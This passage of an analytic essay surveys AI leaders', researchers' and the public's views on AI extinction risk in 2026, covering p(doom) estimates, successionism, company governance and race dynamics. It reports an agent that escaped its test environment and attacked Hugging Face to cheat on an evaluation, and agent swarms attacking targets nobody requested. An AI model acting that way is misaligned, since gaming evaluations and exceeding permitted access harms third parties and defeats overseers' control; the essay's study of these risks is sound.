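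Altman was still the more upbeat of the two in July. That month, an agent powered by two OpenAI models escaped from its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk responded by writing "We are in the Singularity", the point at which technology surpasses human abilities. Altman used the same word on a podcast days later, but he expected the singularity to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He also criticised other AI leaders for warning that AI may be dangerous, according to *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*.

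### The warnings of September 2026

Altman's tone was different by 2 September, when he spoke to Axios at a G20 technology summit in North Carolina. *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that he said models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that progress on alignment and safety would from now on set the pace for companies like his. He also said that he didn't want to "go too doomer" and that everything had gone quite well so far.

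OpenAI's chief scientist went further four days later. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expected AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI (recursive self-improvement) and said he was concerned that nobody was prepared for the consequences. He hoped that labs would slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards were in place, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He wrote about humans losing control of the future but gave no probability of extinction.

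Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had trained models for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic a few months earlier because of its reputation for safety. In posts on X, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he said OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". The first post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

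*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". He didn't say which executives, or at which company. This is one person's report of private conversations, and outsiders can't check it. He told Mills that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had little to gain financially by exaggerating.

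Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed Coxon the same night. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His statement supports Coxon's claim that the people at the top are worried, but not the claim that they hide it from the press.

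Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a television interview transcribed by TPT, a reporter who had spoken to Coxon paraphrased Hubinger's statement as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" of extinction within a decade. Hubinger had given that number as his own estimate and used "we" only for the belief that AI could kill everyone.

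Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee on 9 September. He wrote that he expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers built it before alignment methods had improved, and that most people could then die. Coxon had said something similar when he left a rival company.

### What the companies answered

Neither company immediately replied when the Associated Press asked for comment, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. An Anthropic spokesperson later told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". The spokesperson cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its policy on when to slow down. The company also said that the world would benefit if the industry found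 a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, but worried about the superintelligence that might result from recursive self-improvement.

None of this contradicts Coxon about the danger. Anthropic disputed the charge of irresponsibility and left the forecast alone.

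Amodei answered on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for having changed his mind over the previous few months. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

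He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he thought the models were good enough to learn from and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

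Amodei also spoke to CNN and CBS News at around the same time. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about the risks. This is a serious accusation from the head of one of the industry's largest companies. It partly supports Coxon's complaint about guarded public language, although Amodei was talking about the industry and Coxon's complaint extended to people he had worked with.

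### What the estimates measure

The percentages in these stories often aren't comparable because they refer to different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "doom" may mean that everyone dies, that civilisation collapses or that humans lose control of society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several of the estimates together, including one from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer. Hinton doesn't run a company, but his estimate often appears alongside those of executives.

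| Who | Estimate | What it measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | His own words, in Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome" | Summary by Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | As high as 20% | p(doom), undefined | Summary by Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% within a decade | AI killing all humans | His own words, in VandeHei and Allen |
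| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | No figure | "Most people" dying after a permanent loss of control | His own words, in Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Summary by Axios |

Hubinger's estimate is the most precise because he named both the outcome and a time limit. Amodei's 25% is larger but covers a much wider range of outcomes. His interviewer asked about the destruction of humanity, but he gave the chance of a very bad future, so 25% is his probability of extinction only if he thinks every such future kills everyone. Christiano warned about what he expects if companies build superintelligence with alignment no better than today's, but he didn't estimate how likely they are to do that.

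Even the precise figures are guesses. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". People inside a lab may say 10% to mean that nobody knows. Outsiders tend to hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. They have a point, because someone who has no idea whether a plane will crash shouldn't put passengers on it.

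### How the audience changes the wording

Altman chose different words for different listeners during his visit to the G20 summit, as he had over two weeks in May 2023. He told a journalist that caution was "extremely warranted". His remarks on stage with the US commerce secretary were milder, though they did not contradict this. He called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists" and warned against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism".

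Amodei has often described the risks to general audiences as a sequence. Bias and misinformation come first, then dangerous scientific knowledge, and in the long term an existential threat, when AI may become too autonomous and lock humans out (Fortune, 2025). In his September 2026 essay, he put his main fear, a hijacked internet, only months away. That would be a much smaller disaster than extinction, so he did not necessarily expect the existential threat any sooner, but he was no longer telling people that serious trouble was far away.

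When a company goes public in the United States, it must describe the main risks to its business in a prospectus, known as an S-1, and investors can sue over misleading omissions. Nolan noted in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI would have to disclose risks there, "including perhaps existential ones". A mention of extinction in a prospectus has legal weight but is poor evidence of anyone's beliefs, because lawyers list remote dangers to protect the company, including some its chief executive may not take seriously. An omission would be more revealing if the company's leaders talk about extinction on television.

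Companies can also want less talk of extinction. Mark Zuckerberg hoped to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings when they first met in 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which The Obsolete Newsletter cites. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

### Leaders who call the risk remote

Zuckerberg has fairly consistently played down the risk. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical". In April 2024 he made a much narrower denial, saying that nothing the field would build in the next year came close to posing such risks. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 and said in 2023 that AI was more likely to save people than destroy them. At the end of 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter described Musk as the only current head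 of a Big Tech firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large AI models. He told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there", he said, and compared it to a microwave oven. Pachocki's essay has a good answer to this, which is that engineers understand the training procedure, but the resulting system is "grown more than designed" and sometimes surprises its makers. Huang himself has said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, which suggests he thinks AI needs precautions that a microwave doesn't.

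In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that living things fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people write and run. He therefore considers it a category error to think that AI will one day want to kill anyone. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly argues that intelligence does not automatically come with a drive to dominate.

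Andreessen and LeCun are right that nobody should assume an AI will have an animal's motives, but the danger Pachocki and Amodei describe doesn't require them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into its systems because they were trying to do well on a test. Andreessen and LeCun could fairly reply that cheating on a test is very far from killing eight billion people, and that the incident did little damage.

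LeCun thinks any estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton, who is on the opposite side of the argument, agrees that the numbers are guesses. Axios still reported this as LeCun's position on 9 September 2026, a week after Altman had changed his tone.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has focused on who funds the warnings. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI in November 2025. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but 39% in the United States, thought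 AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

A few rich donors can make an idea more prominent, but the poll is weak evidence that they did, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors paid to spread. He added that wealthy people's belief in a risk does not make it less serious.

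The warnings of September 2026 are harder for Sacks to explain, since several came from people whose companies stood to lose if the public became alarmed. He could answer that Open Philanthropy, one of the donors he blames, has also funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the insiders and the campaigners are not fully independent. That would be a reason to give their agreement less weight, but it wouldn't show that they are wrong.

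## How common these views are

Pollsters and academics have asked thousands of people how likely AI is to destroy humanity, but they have not asked in any large survey whether that would be acceptable. Decent figures therefore exist for how many people fear extinction, while estimates of how many would accept AI as humanity's successor rest on impressions and guesses.

### Counting successionists

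Lanier, a senior researcher at Microsoft, thinks the believers are few but well placed, though this is his own impression. In the extracts from Price's essay on Slashdot, he also says that such sentiments are staples of conversation among AI researchers at dinners and parties. The two remarks are compatible, since people can often discuss an idea that few of them believe.

An essay in AI Frontiers reports estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% would accept it because they think AI will be morally superior. If the two groups don't overlap, they make up roughly one in seven AI professionals. These are one person's estimates of other people's views, and the essay doesn't explain how he reached them.

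AI Frontiers also suggests that some believers may keep quiet to protect their jobs. It cites Michael Druggan, who announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of his posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". If others are staying silent, public statements understate how many people hold these views by an unknown amount.

Daniel Faggella's "Worthy Successor" meetings give a rough idea of how many people are at least curious about these views. About 100 guests came to the one in June 2025, in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). Faggella's invitation to a Wired reporter described the event as "very much focused on posthuman transition", according to an extract from Wired's report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

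The September 2025 symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences, was also by invitation. Sigal Samuel concluded in Vox that successionism "is not a fringe view", partly because staff from AI companies and think tanks came. She doesn't say how many. Some people go to meetings out of curiosity or to meet the other guests. Samuel and the Wired reporter went to write about it, and Brad Carson went to argue that AI should remain a tool.

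Faggella, an organiser of the event, told Carson that he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If he was right, successionists and their sympathisers were a majority there but probably nowhere else in the country, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their view is no longer fringe. The people in that majority also wanted different things. Some were transhumanists, and not everyone accepted the label "AI successionist". Someone could reject Carson's view that AI is merely a tool and still be horrified by the thought of everyone dying.

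### How the definition changes the count

Samuel describes successionists as a distinct subculture, but she links some well-known people to it on weak evidence. Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Guillaume Verdon's computer company. Sam Altman once told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Altman's post is a boast about speed and does not clearly express a view about human survival.

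Émile Torres thinks the count should be much larger. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a family of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them look forward to a future of vastly enhanced or digital minds. Torres calls TESCREAL "the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview" and argues that it is closely linked to pro-extinctionism.

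The argument's first step is to create or become a posthuman species, and its second is for that species to replace humanity. Torres accepts that someone could in theory want only the first, and calls this the "coexistence view". But Torres considers it totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

A person who hopes that humans will survive in changed form, or alongside posthumans, hasn't endorsed extinction just because Torres expects extinction to follow. Torres's forecast may be good, but it is a poor way to find out what people want. Similarly, someone who supports a war because they expect few casualties does not favour mass death, even if their expectation turns out to be terribly wrong.

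Richard Sutton counts as a successionist on any definition because he has publicly accepted humanity's replacement by AI.

Altman is harder to classify. Torres says he doesn't appear to be an AI successionist, but counts him among the pro-extinctionists because he has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence. Altman also signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies. Merging with machines and digitising his brain both sound like ways to stay alive, so a definition of pro-extinctionism that required accepting the end of humanity would exclude him.

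Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, is best known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, and he has campaigned to stop companies from building it. Torres puts him in the same category as Sutton because he once wondered whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, and because, according to Torres, his ideal future consists of digital beings living in huge simulations. The category may be useful for asking who wants biological humans to remain in the very long run, but it is useless for predicting who will support a law against superintelligence.

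AI Frontiers also raises its count by treating total utilitarians as successionists. One of its main pieces of evidence is a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which describes a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Humans would survive under this compromise, and they would be far richer than they are now because the resources being divided are those of the cosmos. The essay's reply that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly pick the AIs is again a prediction about people, not a record of what they want.

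Only a handful of prominent people have accepted humanity's replacement in their own words, as a strict definition requires, but the widest definition includes much of Silicon Valley. Claims that the view is rare and claims that it is widespread can both be correct because they define it differently.

### What researchers say about extinction

Most reports that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" come from one survey. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Across several versions of the question,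 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey. Critics have objected to the questions and to the group's focus on existential risk, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that it asks the question in several ways, reports how much the wording matters, and compared the demographics of respondents and non-respondents. The demographic comparison is useful, but it can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones of the same age and nationality.

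The wording of a survey question can change people's estimates enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, describes a different 2023 survey that asked about human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed examples of unlikely events, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to about 1 in 15 million. Most people have no settled estimate, and asking them for a percentage encourages them to give a small whole number.

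In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers surveyed in June and July 2024. They think this is the largest survey of the field. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology.

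The 3% is consistent with the earlier survey, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance of happening can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also excludes some closely related fears, because O'Donovan and colleagues put "alignment and control" in a separate category, which accounted for another 4%. The result does show that extinction was not most researchers' main concern in 2024.

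Their response rate was even lower. About 7.6% of the 99,516 people they invited started the survey, and they analysed responses from about 4%. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides little evidence about frontier developers in particular.

Both surveys are also old for this field, since they predate the acceleration of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting human extinction.

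For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a costly enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody.

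In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace that development. The signatures are the best available count of views inside these companies, but the statement doesn't mention extinction, and nobody knows how many colleagues read it and declined to sign. The evidence of successionism at the same companies is weaker, consisting of a few conversations and a guest list.

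### Who chose to answer

The highest estimates come from people who already work on the subject. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people due to attend a summit of leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", with individual estimates from 5% to 95%. People who thought the risk negligible would rarely have gone into this work or received an invitation, and one attendee complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas.

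Before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate was even higher, in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted its question from the 2023 survey. The study attributes this partly to self-selection in the audience, though the question had also changed slightly and AI had advanced since the survey. The higher figure is not evidence that the audience knew more than AI researchers.

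The summit survey also shows how people's views on replacement can affect their estimates of the risk. One respondent did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment, provided that human preferences still had a major influence. Another made an exception for deliberately empowering a successor species that kept many human values. Such respondents may give low estimates partly because they consider some kinds of replacement a success. A third respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so the median of 25% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

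### What the public thinks

The American public is at least as worried as the researchers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sixty-three percent thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control.

That was almost a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults took place the week after he resigned, on 13–15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The two polls offered different answer choices, so comparing them can't show whether Coxon's warning changed anyone's mind.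 Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Donald Trump's.

In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published two days later, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

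It's hard to know how deep these beliefs go. If 17% of Americans were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, many more of them would probably be protesting. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Some respondents may have been expressing a general dislike of where AI is going, and "moderate risk" could mean anything from one in a thousand to one in three. But even if the surveys greatly overstate concern, tens of millions of people would still take the danger seriously, and a chief executive who fears extinction is not far from public opinion. About half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% called the warnings marketing.

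Claims about public opinion on replacement are mostly guesswork. Samuel writes that the average person would probably find the successionists' answers repugnant, and AI Frontiers says that the vast majority of the public rejects the worldview behind them. Neither cites a poll, though both are very likely right that most people oppose human extinction. A poll would face the same problem with definitions as the experts do. Nearly everyone would say no if asked whether AI should wipe out humanity, but the answers might be much closer if the question were whether people's grandchildren should be free to move their minds into computers. Torres might well count some of those who said yes to the second question as supporters of replacement.

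## How a leader's belief becomes a company decision

A chief executive's opinion about the future of humanity affects a company only if the chief executive can act on it. Shareholders elect directors, the directors choose a chief executive, and the chief executive makes the big decisions about models or picks the people who do. Shareholders don't normally vote on those decisions, such as whether to release a model, but voting control determines who could dismiss a leader whose decisions had become alarming.

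### Who has the power to decide

Elon Musk has the most control over his company. SpaceX now owns xAI, and Musk had 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX before it sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under SpaceX's prospectus, he can elect a majority of the board while he holds most of the votes in a special class of shares, Class B, and the rest while he holds most of the votes overall. Only Class B shareholders can vote to remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. According to Fortune (2026), fund overseers complained in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself.

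Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the brokerage Webull, so he too can replace directors who oppose him.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also gives its founders extra votes, but they don't run it. As of 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes, through shares that carry ten votes each. Page stepped down as chief executive in 2019. He is the clearest case of someone with both a reported successionist view and real voting power over a frontier developer. But he would need support from Brin or other shareholders to win a vote, and the reports of his view describe conversations from about a decade ago.

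Sam Altman has less formal protection from dismissal. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. OpenAI confidentially submitted a prospectus to regulators in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so the public could not see what voting rights it proposed for new shareholders. An earlier OpenAI board used its legal power to fire Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, but the staff objected and he was back within days.

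Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, and the share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

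On paper, the trust is an unusually strong outside check. In October 2026 its trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body", and reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. The trustees can dismiss directors, but they may have trouble recognising a dangerous decision about a model in time.

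Richard Sutton has no such power at any of the five companies. His reputation brings him an audience that includes people who train models at frontier developers, so he may affect which views researchers consider respectable. But his view could change a release only if someone with authority adopted it. Employees have more influence than an admired outsider, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023, but they usually have to act together.

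### How much risk a successionist would accept

A leader who would welcome AI as humanity's successor might take bigger risks with human survival. A short calculation can illustrate how much bigger, though nobody has shown that any company reasons this way.

Let V be the value that the leader puts on human survival, b the benefit of building a new AI system, and p the chance that the system kills everyone. If the leader sees no value in a world without humans, the expected loss is pV, and building looks worthwhile as long as b is larger than that. Now suppose that the leader thinks an AI civilisation would be worth a share s of what human survival is worth. Extinction then costs the leader only (1 − s)V, and the highest acceptable risk, p\*, becomes:

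p\* = b / ((1 − s)V)

With a benefit equal to 1% of V, the limit rises as follows.

| Value of an AI successor, as a share of human survival (s) | Highest acceptable extinction risk (p\*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100% |

Mild sympathy for AI successors makes little difference to the extinction risk a leader would accept. A leader who thinks them half as valuable as humanity would accept a risk of 2% instead of 1%. The acceptable risk rises sharply only when the leader values them almost as much as humanity. At 99% of humanity's value, the leader would build the system even if it were certain to kill everyone.

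The formula assumes that extinction always leaves behind a successor worth having. Scott Alexander's worry that the machines might be unconscious is a reason to doubt this. If the leader sees only a 50% chance that AIs that had killed everyone would have lives of any value, an s of 0.9 drops to 0.45 and the limit falls from 10% to about 1.8%, which would make a successionist nearly as cautious as anyone else.

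A leader with no sympathy for successors can also arrive at a limit of 10% by thinking that the benefits of AI are worth 10% of V. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might well think this. So when a company takes a large risk, outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether its leader cares less about humanity, expects more from the technology, or has underestimated p.

The benefit b can be purely personal to a founder, such as wealth, fame or the excitement of seeing superintelligence arrive, while everybody else bears most of the possible loss. A sufficiently selfish leader would accept a high risk to other people without having any theory about who should inherit the universe.

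### The argument for building it first

A leader who would hate to see humanity replaced may still decide to build AI, reasoning that someone more careless will otherwise do it. Let p be the risk from the company's own system, q the risk from a rival's system, and r the chance that the rival builds if the company stays out. Staying out leaves a risk of r × q, so by this reasoning the company builds if p is lower than that.

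Suppose a rival has a 90% chance of building an advanced AI system, and that system would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The risk from staying out is then 18%. A company that thinks its own system would have a 15% chance of causing human extinction can say that building it makes the world safer by three percentage points. These figures are invented, but they fall within the range that some people in the industry give for the risk of catastrophe.

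The argument has some force, because a careful developer that closes down leaves its careless competitors running, and governments lose one of the companies most willing to tell them about the danger. But the calculation depends on the rival stopping once the company has entered. If the rival remains just as likely to build, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the systems kills everyone is about 30%, well above the 18% from staying out. Entering reduces the risk only if the first system somehow protects people from the second, or if the company's example makes the rival stop or take more care.

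The argument also fails when every company uses it. Two developers might each put their own risk at 15% and the other's at 20%. Each builds because it expects the other to, which makes both predictions come true. By either company's figures, the combined risk is then 32%, when it would have been zero if neither had built.

Two rivals can't both be right that the other is more dangerous. A company that is no safer than its rival can never satisfy the condition, because r can't exceed 1. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can’t Fire* that AI labs race because they fear each other, and that each chief executive "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". At least one of them must be wrong, but people who have raised billions of dollars on the strength of their own judgement may be slow to doubt it.

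A third problem is that a company can make its own prediction come true. Suppose that r, the chance that the rival builds, was only 50% before the company entered. Staying out would have meant a 10% risk, so a company whose own risk from building was 15% should have stayed out. Instead it enters, alarms the rival and attracts investors to the field, and r rises to 90%. The company's leaders can then cite the rival's rapid progress as proof that they were right. Building makes sense here only if r is above 75%, and the company should judge that by the value of r before it entered.

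Musk believes something like this happened in real life. In a July 2026 interview with the editor of The Economist, he said that the founding of OpenAI, and later Anthropic's split from it, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). His account calls for some caution because he competes with both companies, but he was also admitting that a project he funded had backfired.

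Developers could escape the trap if they all slowed down together, since a believable agreement would lower r for everyone. Anthropic's prospectus shows a single company's reluctance to go first. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow development only if the whole industry does. By his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Just the month before, Amodei had given AI's growing role in building its own successors as a reason to slow down.

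### Companies founded out of fear

Beliefs about extinction have most clearly influenced the founding of companies. Much of that history begins with a quarrel between Musk and Page. According to a New York Times account, Page told guests at a party that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. He later said it was "the last straw" when Page called him a "specieist".

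Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind for more than $500 million in 2014, while Page was its chief executive. Musk had tried to talk Demis Hassabis out of selling. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", according to Walter Isaacson's biography.

The uncertain date of the quarrel makes it hard to connect to Musk's appeal to Hassabis. If the quarrel took place in 2015, it came after the sale and can't explain the appeal. Isaacson puts it in 2013, which would fit, and Musk and Page clashed over AI more than once. None of this shows why Page wanted DeepMind. A search company had strong commercial reasons to buy one of the world's best AI laboratories, and a chief executive who had never thought about digital life might have paid the same price.

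The link from belief to action is stronger for OpenAI, founded at the end of 2015. Musk says he backed it to offset Google's near-total control of AI, and he gave it about $38 million while it was a non-profit (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). He had been warning publicly about superintelligence since 2014 and objected specifically to Page, which suggests that he wasn't worried only about Google's market share, though that worry alone might have led someone to do the same. If his account is true, Page's reported successionism changed the course of the industry by frightening Musk into funding a competitor.

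Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's work on AI. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year, and in 2023 Musk started xAI, also a for-profit. He then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that a jury rejected the suit in May 2026. Musk's recollections of why he founded OpenAI were useful to him in that case, so his warnings from 2014 are better evidence of his motives than anything he has said since.

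Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and said they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. The company's legal structure reflects that concern. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a plan for the trust's trustees to elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. Founders who cared only about money would have had little reason to give up a majority of the board.

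OpenAI was supposed to be the safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic the safer alternative to OpenAI. Both may have improved the industry's habits, but each also became a powerful competitor that the others had to keep up with, which raised r in the race argument.

### Has successionism ever decided a release?

Nobody appears to have traced the release of an AI model to a successionist belief. The AI Frontiers essay that argues most forcefully for such a connection relies on a hypothetical example. Convincing evidence would have to show that a leader approved a model despite a serious warning and gave the value of AI successors as a reason. The evidence would be stronger if it also showed that colleagues with the same financial interests had wanted to wait. Companies rarely publish such records, so the lack of a documented case doesn't prove that none exists.

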